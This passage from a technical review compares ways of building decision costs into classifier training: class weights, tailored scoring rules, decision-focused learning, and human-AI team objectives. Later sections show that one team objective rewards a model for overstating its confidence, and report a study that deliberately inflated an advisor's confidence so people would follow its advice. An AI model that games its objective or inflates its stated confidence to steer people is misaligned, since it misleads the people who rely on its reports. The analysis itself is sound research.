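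If half the patients in a group are sick, a feature might split them into two equal groups, with 40% sick in one and 60% in the other. Learning this feature would lower the average loss by 0.020 under plain log-loss, but by only 0.007 with weights of 1.8 for sick patients and 0.2 for healthy ones (a ratio of 9 to 1, with the same total as two weights of 1). The weighted score would change from 0.90 for everyone to 0.86 for one group and 0.93 for the other, so the feature would hardly affect the output. With weights of 99 to 1, every probability between 0.1 and 0.9 becomes a score above 0.91, which leaves gradient descent almost no slope to follow.

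A direct reply to this work, by Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, includes a formula for the effect at each probability. Compared with plain log-loss, class weights multiply the reward for a small improvement in what the model knows by

w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁).

| True probability | Score with 9-to-1 weights | Relative reward, weights 1.8 and 0.2 | Relative reward, weights 9 and 1 |
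|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

In both columns, the reward for learning falls as the probability rises. Its overall level depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. If a developer enters weights of 9 and 1, the reward is larger than under plain log-loss at every probability. Gans warns that the flattening argument can fail whenever either weight exceeds 1.

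Autor and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that larger weights don't help in practice, because the developer would have to take smaller training steps to compensate. This reply is reasonable for plain gradient descent but less convincing when training includes a penalty for complexity. The penalty stays the same size while the loss grows, so it restrains the model less.

In the table, weights of 1.8 and 0.2 give the same reward as plain log-loss at the decision threshold of 0.1. The reward is smaller at higher probabilities, but the tool flags every patient there anyway. Splitting a 50% group into 40% and 60% changes no decision at a threshold of 0.1, so it's not obvious that a clinic with this threshold should mind if the model misses the split.

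This might matter if the same feature also separates patients with a 5% probability from those with a 15% probability, or if a neural network has to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. Autor and colleagues note that weighting increases the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could conceivably be better where the early stages of learning are very easy. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

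### The X-ray and image experiments

Autor and colleagues therefore ran experiments on two kinds of images. The first was a set of 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding, and they trained a 121-layer neural network to predict the label. The second was CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures of objects and animals, for which they fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network. In most of the tasks, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. For the CIFAR pictures, this was the hardest class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. In one further X-ray task, they weighted every class by its rarity.

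They trained each network five times with the class weights and five times on plain log-loss. They then applied the distortion formula to the plain networks' scores, so that both sets of scores reflected the same costs. Weighted loss is the class-weighted log-loss on test images, and lower is better. Classification utility weights each correct answer by its class, and higher is better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post |
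|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

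In all seven tasks, the networks trained on the weighted loss had a higher weighted loss on average than the ex post networks. In six of the tasks, even the worst ex post run had a lower weighted loss than the best run with weighted training. The exception was infiltration, the most common of the four diseases tested separately.

The comparison also included unadjusted scores, which did worse than weighted training on the pneumonia task, on both weighted loss and utility. A developer who trains on log-loss and leaves the cutoff at 0.5 has ignored the costs, and would have done better to use class weights. The ovarian tumour model that flagged only 31% of malignant cases failed in the same way.

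### Weaknesses of the experiments

The effect on decisions was much smaller than the effect on the loss. Utility was the same to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and differed by 0.001 for cats. Pneumonia had the largest gain, about 6%, but only 0.3% of the training images had that label. If the test set had a similar share, it contained about 55 cases. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that utility depends heavily on single images when a rare class has so much weight. The worst ex post run for pneumonia equalled but did not beat the best run with weighted training, at 0.296.

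They also reported each run at its best point on the test data. For the X-ray networks, this was whichever of 40 passes through the training images gave the best test result. A developer has to decide when to stop training without seeing the test labels, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because both methods had the same advantage and the ex post scores for pneumonia had the lower weighted loss after every pass. But the training settings were standard, and a developer committed to class weights might have tuned them for the weighted loss.

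All seven tasks had more than two classes, but many review tasks, such as screening for a single disease, have only two. Autor and colleagues report that three of them had earlier studied pneumonia alone, as a yes-or-no question, and found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small. The experiments also involved no human reviewers and didn't test tailored losses, which remain proper scoring rules and so don't distort the score in this way.

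The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The training set would have contained about 190 images of pneumonia, and 99-to-1 weights give these nearly a quarter of the total weight. A model that depends so heavily on a few images will be sensitive to their quirks, so weighted training might do worse because its estimates are noisier, even if the rewards for learning were unchanged.

Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the classical result that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They reject it because it implies that the plain scores should win even without adjustment. But the plain scores don't account for the costs, so they could lose on a weighted measure however precise they were. The experiments are good evidence that heavy class weights can make a model worse, but they are weaker evidence about the cause.

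### A result for every decision problem

Gans asks when plain training is better for all users, whatever their costs. He treats training as acquiring information. Each distinction a model learns lowers its loss but uses up limited data, computing time or capacity. If class weights reduce the reward for every distinction, training stops at a less informative model, with probabilities closer to the overall rate.

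Suppose plain training separates patients into two equal groups with risks of 5% and 25%. A miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold for flagging a patient is a risk of 20%. Clearing the first group and flagging the second costs 0.475 per patient on average. If weighted training can only separate the patients into groups with risks of 12% and 18%, the best policy is to clear everyone, which costs 0.60. Changing the cutoff later cannot recover the difference, because the weighted model's scores don't identify which patients were in the 25% group. Better information never makes the best available decision worse, so under Gans's conditions plain training is at least as good for every set of costs.

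The same reasoning favours log-loss over squared error. The weight function of log-loss is at least 4 at every threshold, while that of squared error is always 2, so log-loss rewards every distinction more. This comparison also depends on how the losses are scaled. Multiplying squared error by three raises its weight to 6, which is more than the log-loss weight of 4 at a threshold of 0.5.

Gans's result assumes that people can turn a probability into the best action without effort. When he adds a penalty for attention that rises with the amount of information in the score, weighted training can do better than log-loss training, because a coarser score is easier to use and the weights build part of the user's calculation into it.

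The result also requires one of the two models to be at least as informative as the other for every decision. Gans calls this a substantive restriction. The spiral example violates it, because log-loss gave the better model for a threshold of 0.5 and the concentrated loss gave the better one for 0.3. A developer who knows the threshold will be 0.3 should use the concentrated loss.

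## The case for putting decision costs into the training loss

The case for putting decision costs into the training loss is that if a model cannot match the true probabilities everywhere, it should be most accurate where a small change in the predicted probability would change the decision.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describe this as a choice between using a small number of parameters to fit all the data as well as possible and using them to get the costly cases right. In their example, two clouds of points overlap. The positive cloud lies slightly to the right and is wider than it is tall, while the negative cloud lies slightly higher and is taller than it is wide. The best straight boundary turns as the costs change, and the boundaries for the two most extreme cost ratios are at right angles. As in the spiral example, the boundary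 of a linear model trained on log-loss keeps the same slope at every threshold.

The effect on costs was smaller than one would expect from these angles. With ten training cases, none of the cost-sensitive methods could reliably find the right direction. With large samples, the log-loss model came fairly close to the lowest cost any straight line could achieve, because most of its extra errors were on cases where errors had a low cost.

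### Class weights, case weights and tailored losses

Three ways to put costs into the loss are easy to confuse. Class weights multiply the loss on each case by a number set for its class. Case weights let that multiplier vary within a class, for example with the size of a loan. A tailored loss uses the same multiplier for every case but replaces the logarithm with a different curve.

| Method | Penalty for a positive case with score q | Score from a model that fits perfectly |
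|---|---|---|
| Class weights | −log q times a constant for the class | Distorted in the same way for every case |
| Case weights | −log q times what is at stake in the case | Distorted differently from case to case |
| Tailored loss | A different function of q | The true probability |

For any pair of class weights, the emphasis of training moves only halfway from 0.5 to the threshold on the log-odds scale. The fitting weight of an ordinary logistic regression peaks at 0.5, and multiplying it by Gans's formula for the relative reward gives the fitting weight under class weights. With weights of 9 and 1, the threshold is 0.1, but the fitting weight peaks at 0.25.

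### Class weights as a bound on the cost

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra nevertheless prefer class weights to the other methods they tested, partly because the class-weighted log-loss is an upper bound on a smoothed version of the decision cost. The true cost of a case is a step function, which is zero for a correct decision and the full cost of the error for a wrong one. They replace the step with a smooth curve, the cost of the error multiplied by the probability the model gave the wrong label. If a miss costs 9, a sick patient to whom the model gave a probability q of being sick adds 9(1 − q) to the smoothed cost and −9 log q to the weighted log-loss. Since −log q is never smaller than 1 − q, a low weighted log-loss guarantees a low smoothed cost.

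The bound is close when the model is right and loose when it is badly wrong. Leaving out the factor of 9, the smoothed cost and the log-loss are 0.10 and 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.50 and 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.99 and 4.61 at 0.01. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the weighted log-loss while adding little to the cost. The bound also applies only to the smoothed cost. A sick patient just below the cutoff of 0.5 has a true cost of 9 but a weighted log-loss of only 6.2. Taking logarithms to base 2 multiplies the loss by 1.44, which makes it a bound on the true cost as well.

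The smoothed cost is closer to the developer's real aim than weighted log-loss is, but it isn't convex. Dmochowski and colleagues therefore ran their optimiser from 100 random starting points and kept the best result, whereas weighted log-loss needs only one run.

They compared the methods on five real datasets, using linear models and invented costs. On the two smallest, with 306 and 748 cases, putting costs into training was little better than changing the threshold afterwards. On two larger ones, with about 19,000 and 33,000 cases, the smoothed cost led to visibly lower decision costs than log-loss with an adjusted threshold. The fifth contained 41,438 brain recordings, only 830 of them positive, and weighted log-loss did almost as well on it as the smoothed cost.

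The need for data is a limitation. Dmochowski and colleagues warn that heavy weights make the effective size of the training set closer to the number of costly cases than to the total. The model may then overfit those few cases, as it may have done with pneumonia in Autor and colleagues' experiments.

### Costs that differ between cases

In the example of Elkan's bank, each case's weight is the dollar gap between the right and the wrong decision. For a $1,000 payment, the weight is $1,020 if the payment is fraudulent and $40 if it is legitimate. For a $100 payment, the weights are $120 and $22.

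The ratio of the two weights gives each payment's threshold, which a bank can apply just as well after ordinary training. But the weights also make a fraudulent $1,000 payment count 8.5 times as much in training as a fraudulent $100 payment, whereas plain log-loss treats them equally. If the model must get some payments wrong, the bank would rather they were small ones.

Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, give a general form of this method. They weight each case by the cost of deciding it wrongly minus the cost of deciding it correctly, given its true label. They prove that if the model can take any form, minimising the weighted log-loss leads to the best decision in every case, even if the true probabilities don't follow a logistic formula.

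For a model of limited form, they prove an upper bound on the extra cost of its decisions. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of cases per parameter grows, and shrinks faster if few cases are close to their thresholds. The other part depends on the gap between the lowest weighted log-loss the model can reach and the lowest any model could reach. More data doesn't reduce this gap. The guarantee is therefore weakest for misspecified models, which give the best reason for putting costs into training.

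Case weights can even make a model misspecified. They shift the log-odds the model must learn by the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights. The shift is 3.2 for the $1,000 payment and 1.7 for the $100 payment. Because it isn't a linear function of the amount, a linear model that could represent the true log-odds may not be able to represent the shifted ones. The neural network that Babii and colleagues propose avoids much of this problem because it takes each case's threshold as a direct input to its last layer.

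Dmochowski and colleagues tested case weights on records of 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank. For each policy, they measured the average gain per applicant, in Deutschmarks, over putting the money in government bonds. Log-loss with an adjusted threshold for each loan gained 3.0, weighted log-loss 19.8 and the smoothed cost 21.2, with standard errors of 18.1, 14.7 and 11.9. The averages alone are therefore weak evidence of a difference. A sign test favoured both cost-based methods (p < 0.01), but it counts how often one method does better than another, not by how much.

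Babii and colleagues applied their weights to pretrial detention, using records of 11,181 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The costs came from a published cost-benefit analysis and varied with the alleged crime and the length of detention. The team also doubled most of these costs for African-American defendants, to show how a policymaker could build a view of racial justice into the loss. With logistic regression, weighting reduced the overall cost by about 12%, from 6,680 to 5,909. The weighted model detained 28 more people who went on to reoffend and 38 more who did not. Its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.69 for the unweighted model.

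The unweighted model in this test treated all errors as equally costly. The result shows that taking costs into account helps, but not that it helps more during training than afterwards. The loan test is more relevant to that comparison because its log-loss model also had the right threshold for each applicant.

### How to tailor a loss

Hand and Vinciotti tailored a logistic regression in 2003 by giving more weight to cases with scores near the threshold. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimising a proper scoring rule whose weight function peaks there. They proposed a more flexible set of weight functions, called the Beta family:

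ω(q) = q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1).

Log-loss has α = β = 0 and squared error has α = β = 1. A developer tailors the loss in four steps:

1. Calculate the decision threshold c from the costs.
2. Choose α and β so that α/(α + β) = c, which puts the mean of the weight curve at the threshold. For c = 0.3, the pair could be 3 and 7, or 6 and 14.
3. Choose how narrow the curve should be. Its standard deviation is the square root of c(1 − c)/(α + β + 1), which is 0.14 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second. Buja and colleagues suggest comparing decision costs on held-out data to find the best width.
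4. Train on the resulting loss and act on cases with scores above c.

The table gives the weight at several thresholds relative to the weight at 0.3.

| Threshold | Log-loss | α = 3, β = 7 | α = 6, β = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.009 | 0.000004 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.0001 | Almost 0 |

Some of these losses have simple formulas. For a threshold of 0.25, setting α = 1 and β = 3 gives a penalty of (1 − q)⁴/4 for a positive case and q²/2 − 2q³/3 + q⁴/4 for a negative one. The largest possible penalties are 0.25 and 0.083, which have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

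A curve whose mean is at the threshold may have its peak elsewhere. With α = 1 and β = 9, the mean is 0.1 but the weight is greatest at zero. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead describes its curves by the peak, which is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) when α and β are both above 1. The mean and peak are close together in a narrow curve, but with a broad curve and an extreme threshold, a developer should check where the peak is.

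Tailored losses can also represent a review region, which class weights cannot. A sum of proper scoring rules is also proper, so the developer of the screening tool could add one curve around the lower edge of 0.033 to another around the upper edge of 0.70. The first curve should have nine times the total weight of the second to match the costs at the two edges.

### The loss of convexity

Tailoring the loss makes training harder. Buja and colleagues show that, in a logistic regression, a loss in the Beta family is convex only if α and β are both between −1 and 0. This range includes log-loss but not tailored losses, which use positive α and β.

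Training with a narrow curve also does little to correct confident mistakes, far less than training with squared error. With α = 6 and β = 14, one training step changes the log-odds about four million times less for a sick patient with a score of 0.01 than for one with a score of 0.3.

Buja and colleagues discuss two ways to make fitting more stable. The first is to replace the logistic formula, which turns the model's weighted sum of features into a score, with a formula matched to the loss. This restores convexity, but for a tailored loss the matching formula is defined only for a limited range of sums, and a linear model can easily produce sums outside it. The second is to shrink every coefficient except the constant. They argue that estimates are fairly stable when the model's scores are less extreme than the true probabilities on both sides of the threshold, and a little shrinkage can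 produce such scores. An overfitted model's scores are more extreme than the true probabilities, and its estimates are at greater risk of being unstable.

### Tests of tailored losses

Buja and colleagues tested tailoring on medical records of Pima women, a standard dataset for predicting diabetes. Removing records with certain missing values left 724 women. They split these records at random 400 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. On 200 of the splits they fitted an ordinary logistic regression. On the other 200 they fitted a linear model with a loss tailored to a threshold of 0.9, where a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss. They compared the two models' decision costs at four thresholds.

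| Threshold used for testing | Result of tailoring to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | Slightly worse |
| 0.80 | No clear difference |
| 0.90 | Better, borderline significance |
| 0.95 | Significantly better |

The clearest gain was at 0.95 rather than 0.9, possibly because the loss put more emphasis on 0.95. Buja and colleagues report more than one pair of values for α and β, all with α/(α + β) = 0.9 and β no larger than 1. With such values, the weight keeps rising all the way to 1.

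The test is modest evidence because all 400 splits reuse the same 724 women. The significance test shows that the two methods behave differently on this dataset, but not that the gain would recur elsewhere. The test also left out low thresholds, where tailoring might have helped more. In a simpler model with two features, only the boundary at 0.1 clearly differed in direction from the others.

*Learning cost sensitive binary classification rules* (Rybizki, 2014) compares log-loss with a loss tailored to the threshold of 1/11, using a simulation in which Rybizki knew whether the model was correct. A miss cost 100, a false alarm cost 10, and half the cases were positive. Each of the 500 runs fitted linear models to 200 training cases by boosting, which builds a model in many small steps.

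When the logistic formula was correct, the average cost per case was 3.88 with log-loss and 4.13 with the tailored loss. In a harder problem, one class was twice as spread out as the other in every direction, so no straight boundary could be right. The average cost was then 4.96 with log-loss and 4.53 with the tailored loss. Flagging everyone would have cost 5.00, so the log-loss model saved less than 1% and the tailored one about 9%. The tailored loss kept its advantage when the true cost ratio was about 8 or 12 to 1 instead of the assumed 10 to 1.

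Rybizki found that narrower curves were not always practical because fitting became unstable with very large values of α and β. She also tested decision trees, where the loss used to choose the splits made little difference. Using costs to decide how far to prune mattered more, which fits Elkan's concern about pruning. But these were mostly poor models, with higher decision costs than flagging everyone.

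Both sets of results fit Buja and colleagues' expectation that tailoring helps simple models, such as linear ones, more than flexible ones. They also show that tailoring can do harm, because a developer who tailors a model that was already correct loses some of the efficiency of log-loss and gains nothing.

### Decision-focused learning

Many decisions have more than two options. The screening tool with a reader has three, and a delivery company may choose among thousands of routes. Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to all such problems by training a model on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to.

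Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, credits the standard loss to Elmachtoub and Grigas, who called it the Smart Predict-then-Optimize loss, or SPO loss. The model predicts the cost of each option, and the user picks the option with the lowest predicted cost. Then

SPO loss = actual cost of the chosen option − actual cost of the best option in hindsight.

For a sick patient in the screening example, clearing costs 9, review costs 0.3 and flagging costs nothing. A score of 0.02 leads to clearing and an SPO loss of 9. Any score between 0.033 and 0.70 leads to review and a loss of 0.3. With only two options, the SPO loss is the cost of the error.

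Suppose the clinic has two equally large groups of patients, with true probabilities of 0.05 and 0.40, and two models to choose from. The best policy is to review both groups.

| Model | Scores for the two groups | Average log-loss | Decisions | Average SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 and 0.40 | 0.44 | Clear, review | 0.375 |
| B | 0.05 and 0.60 | 0.48 | Review, review | 0.300 |

Model A has the lower log-loss, but its small error in the first group moves predictions across the edge of the review region, which changes whether people review those cases. Model B's much larger error in the second group doesn't change any decisions.

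A developer usually can't train on the SPO loss directly because it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, as with a loss that has all its weight on one threshold. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a smoother substitute called SPO+, and Liu describes several later alternatives. Some methods predict the best decision without predicting costs first. Others record how much different prediction errors would have cost and use those records to learn a loss that is easier to train on.

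According to Liu, training on decision costs can do better than ordinary training when the model is misspecified, but tends to learn more slowly when the model has the right form. This is because turning a prediction into a decision discards information. If a patient is sick, scores of 0.05 and 0.60 that lead to the same decision have the same SPO loss, so training on this loss doesn't favor 0.60, even though it is the better prediction. Discarding this information is useful if the model can't fit it anyway, but wasteful otherwise.

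Liu also applies the idea to collecting data. In an example with two routes, one has a fixed cost and the other's cost depends on conditions. When conditions make one route clearly cost less, more observations of those conditions improve the predictions but not the choice. Observations are far more useful when they come from conditions that make the two costs close. A hospital with a limited budget for confirming diagnoses could likewise concentrate on patients with scores near a threshold.

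### When the costs change

The obvious objection is that costs change after training. A model tailored to one threshold may do worse at others, as happened at 0.5 in the Pima test, and Dmochowski and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted model needs retraining whenever the weights change. Retraining is less of a problem for small linear models, which gain the most from tailoring and take little compute to refit, than for large neural networks.

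If the developer knows only a range of plausible costs, a broader curve can cover it. Buja and colleagues argue that when costs are imprecise, a model should do well across the range instead of being optimal at one point. Zhu and colleagues choose such curves for evaluating medical models. Beta curves with α = 2 and β = 8 or α = 3 and β = 15 both peak at a threshold of 1/8, where a miss costs seven times as much as a false alarm. The second curve is narrower, so it suits a population whose members have similar costs or a developer who is more certain about the costs.

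A broad curve loses some of the benefit of tailoring, because a limited model must again compromise between thresholds. If the costs differ between identifiable groups, separate models avoid this compromise. Zhu and colleagues give the example of surgery for cancer, where the right threshold might be a 10% risk of progression for younger patients and 20% for older ones, who generally have less to gain. A hospital could fit one linear model tailored to the 10% threshold and another to the 20% threshold. It could train both on all patients' records instead of splitting the data by age.

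## The case for training on what people accept and override

Class weights and tailored losses assume that the model's score directly determines the action. Under selective review, the person chooses which recommendations to accept, so the model's mistakes cause harm only when the person accepts them. Several research teams have therefore trained models on team utility, which counts human effort as well as errors. On this view, a model that can't be accurate everywhere should prioritize the cases where people rely on it.

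### When to accept a recommendation

Bansal and colleagues start by assigning each decision a payoff, which is 1 if it is correct and −β if it is wrong. They subtract a further λ for time and effort when the person solves the case instead of accepting the recommendation.

| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

They assume that the person solves any case correctly with probability a, takes the model's confidence at face value and chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to the label it recommends. With confidence r, accepting is worth r − (1 − r)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

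r ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

For a person who is always right, with an effort cost of 0.5 and an error penalty of 1, the accept threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. On a yes-or-no question, they accept a negative recommendation at scores up to 0.25 and a positive one at scores of 0.75 or more. They solve the cases in between themselves, for a payoff of 0.5. This is Chow's rule again, with those cases as the review region. With the same effort cost and penalty, someone who is right 80% of the time should accept at a confidence of 0.55 or more. If the error penalty is 5, even someone who is always right should accept only at a confidence of about 0.92 or more.

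### Training on team utility

If the person would solve the case, the training objective equals the payoff from solving, which is 0.5 in this example. If the person would accept the model's answer, it equals (1 + β)h − β, where h is the probability the model gave to the true label. With an error penalty of 1, this is 2h − 1. Bansal and colleagues call the average of these values expected utility. They also report empirical utility, which takes each payoff directly from the table. The two measures compare as follows for a sick patient.

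| Score | Person's response | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Accepts "healthy" | −0.9 | −1 |
| 0.40 | Solves the case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | Solves the case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | Accepts "sick" | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1.00 | Accepts "sick" | 1 | 1 |

Expected utility is flat between 0.25 and 0.75, so gradient descent has no slope to follow there. The first experiments failed because models with random starting parameters gave uncertain scores to most cases, and the objective stayed constant throughout training. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a model they had already trained on log-loss, so their method still requires log-loss training.

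### Results on six datasets

They tested the method on two synthetic datasets (Scenario1 and Moons) and four real ones: German loan applications, credit-risk data from the company FICO, criminal records for predicting reoffending, and hospital records from MIMIC for predicting deaths in hospital. For each dataset, they trained a linear model and a small neural network and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. They simulated a perfectly accurate person rather than recruiting real people, and used the accept threshold of 0.75 to determine which recommendations that simulated person would accept.

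The table gives the results for the linear models. "Team" means further training on expected utility.

| Dataset | Expected utility, log-loss | Expected utility, team | Empirical utility, log-loss | Empirical utility, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| German credit | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| MIMIC | 0.694 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
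| Moons | 0.687 | 0.766 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Scenario1 | 0.524 | 0.626 | 0.593 | 0.654 |

Across both types of model, expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, but empirical utility rose in only three, all on synthetic data.

The neural network on Scenario1 is the best example of the method's benefits. After log-loss training, it classified essentially every case correctly, but its confidence was below 0.75 so often that the person had to solve about 29% of the cases. After team training, its accuracy fell to 90%, but empirical utility rose from 0.854 to 0.911. The new errors were mostly on cases the person solved anyway, and the person had less work to do.

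On FICO and the reoffending data, the apparent gain brought expected utility to exactly 0.5, which is what the person gets by solving every case alone. Training had produced models with low confidence on every case, so the person never accepted a recommendation. The log-loss models were both worth having, since Bansal and colleagues' own table gives them empirical utilities of 0.575 and 0.520. The paper nevertheless concludes that the log-loss models made the team worse off than a person working alone, and that such cases raise the question of whether to deploy a model at all.

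On MIMIC, team training raised the linear model's expected utility by 0.066 but lowered its empirical utility by 0.035. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.881 with log-loss training to 0.877 with team training. If the person had accepted every recommendation, utility would have been 0.762 with the log-loss model and 0.754 with the team-trained one. Review therefore added about 0.038 to utility with the log-loss model but only 0.011 after team training, which suggests that the person was now accepting recommendations they should have checked.

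To check whether their optimiser had failed to find the best model, Bansal and colleagues cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. Maximising expected utility still raised it on all six datasets but lowered empirical utility on five. They attribute this to a familiar problem in machine learning, in which a model improves on the loss used for training but not on the measure used for testing.

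When they searched directly for the highest empirical utility instead, using two features and assuming a perfect reviewer, they found little gain over log-loss on real data. On the test data, the gains were 0.005 for MIMIC and 0.007 for reoffending. The other two real datasets showed small losses, which they attributed to overfitting.

### A reward for overstated confidence

Judging by the formulas, a more specific cause may be that expected utility rewards the model for overstating its confidence, because it rises linearly with the stated probability when the person accepts a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues do not mention this cause.

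If a group of cases is positive 80% of the time and the model scores each case 0.8, each positive case contributes 0.6 and each negative case −0.6, so the average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a score of 1.0, the contributions are 1 and −1, and the average is 0.6. Either way, the person accepts the same recommendation, and its real value is 0.6. The objective gives the calibrated score of 0.8 a lower value because it counts the uncertainty twice, once through the negative cases in the group and again by reducing each contribution when the score is below 1.

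The absolute difference between score and label, which is not a proper scoring rule, has the same fault. Doubling that difference and subtracting the result from 1 gives 2h − 1. Expected utility discourages calibrated scores among accepted recommendations, although Bansal and colleagues say that it encourages calibration.

An honest score can do worse than an uninformative one. For the same group, a score of 0.5 sends every case to the person and yields 0.5, compared with 0.36 for the honest score. This happens whenever the true probability is between 0.75 and about 0.85. People should accept recommendations in this range, but a model does better on the objective by exaggerating or by giving no useful answer.

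| Score for a group that is 80% positive | Objective | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model that could give any score to any case would still lead to the right decisions, although its scores would no longer be probabilities. It would give a score of 1.0 to cases whose true probability was above 0.75 and uncertain scores to cases below that. A limited model can't score each group separately, so raising the scores of cases at 0.8 may also push cases at 0.7 over the accept threshold, which would explain the MIMIC result. Or the limited model may do best on the objective by giving every case an uncertain score, as on FICO.

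The utilities in the results table fit this explanation. If every accepted score were 0 or 1, expected and empirical utility would be identical. After team training, the gap between them shrank from 0.106 to 0.005 on MIMIC and from 0.103 to 0.018 on Moons. Better separation of the classes would also have narrowed the gap, but it should have raised empirical utility as well.

The flaw also affects Bansal and colleagues' other findings. When the person was right 80% of the time, the gain in expected utility on FICO grew from 0.013 to 0.133, and they infer that team training helps most when people are less accurate. That inference may well be true, but they report the pattern only for expected utility, which can rise while the real payoff falls.

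Training for the team doesn't require this particular objective. If people accept exactly when they should, empirical utility is a proper scoring rule with all its weight at 0.25 and 0.75. A developer could spread the weight at those two points into narrow curves, as in a tailored loss for a review region. Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler loss, which follows log-loss in the accept region and is constant in the review region. It has no linear reward for overstatement, but it produced at most marginal gains in empirical utility.

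### Overstating confidence on purpose

Overstating a classifier's confidence can improve real decisions if people are too reluctant to accept its recommendations. Suppose people accept only at a confidence of 0.9, although the payoffs justify accepting from 0.75. If a recommendation has a 0.8 chance of being correct and the classifier reports 0.8, they solve the case themselves, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If it reports 0.9 instead, they accept the recommendation, for an expected payoff of 0.6.

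Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with live participants. People marked their answer to a question with two possible answers on a sliding scale, then saw advice on the same scale and could revise. They changed their answer only about half the time. The team trained small neural networks to predict when people would revise and by how much, then searched for the adjustment to the advice that minimized log-loss on the person's final answer rather than on the advice itself. The best adjustment made the advice more confident.

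They recruited 50 people in the United States for each of four tasks, such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm, and randomly showed each person the original or the adjusted advice. Accuracy improved more with the adjusted advice on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the adjusted advice raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points more than the original did.

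The advice in these tests was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% to 73% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow the advice more often would have helped. Participants also got no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

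### Charging for contradictions

Even good advice can take effort to accept. A doctor whose first impression differs from the model's recommendation has to work out which is right. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) cites research on medical diagnosis by Lebovitz and colleagues, who found that experts may start to ignore a system altogether if reconciling its advice with their own judgement takes too much effort. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the training loss for every time the advice contradicts the expert's judgement.

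Their method, TeamRules, produces short if-then rules instead of scores. It needs to know, for each training case, the person's own decision and the probability that they would accept advice against it. The loss for a case is

(probability of acceptance) × (1 if the team's decision is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person),

where α is the cost of one contradiction compared with one wrong decision. Where no rule applies, the system gives no advice and the person's own decision stands.

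Suppose α is 0.3 and the person would accept contrary advice 80% of the time. If the person is wrong in a share w of the cases covered by a rule, contradicting them reduces the loss when 0.8 × (2w − 1) is greater than 0.3. The rule therefore has to be right in at least 69% of the cases where it contradicts the person. If the person would accept the advice only half the time, the rule has to be right in at least 80% of those cases. When α reaches 1, the best policy is never to contradict anyone.

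Wolczynski and colleagues simulated all the people in their experiments. On the FICO data, each simulated person guessed at random on some cases and was always right on the others. One kind accepted advice only where they were guessing, another accepted it only where they were already right, and a third fell in between. The table gives the share of wrong final decisions when contradictions carried no penalty. The ordinary rules were trained for accuracy and gave advice on every case.

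| When the simulated person accepts advice | Person alone | With ordinary rules | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
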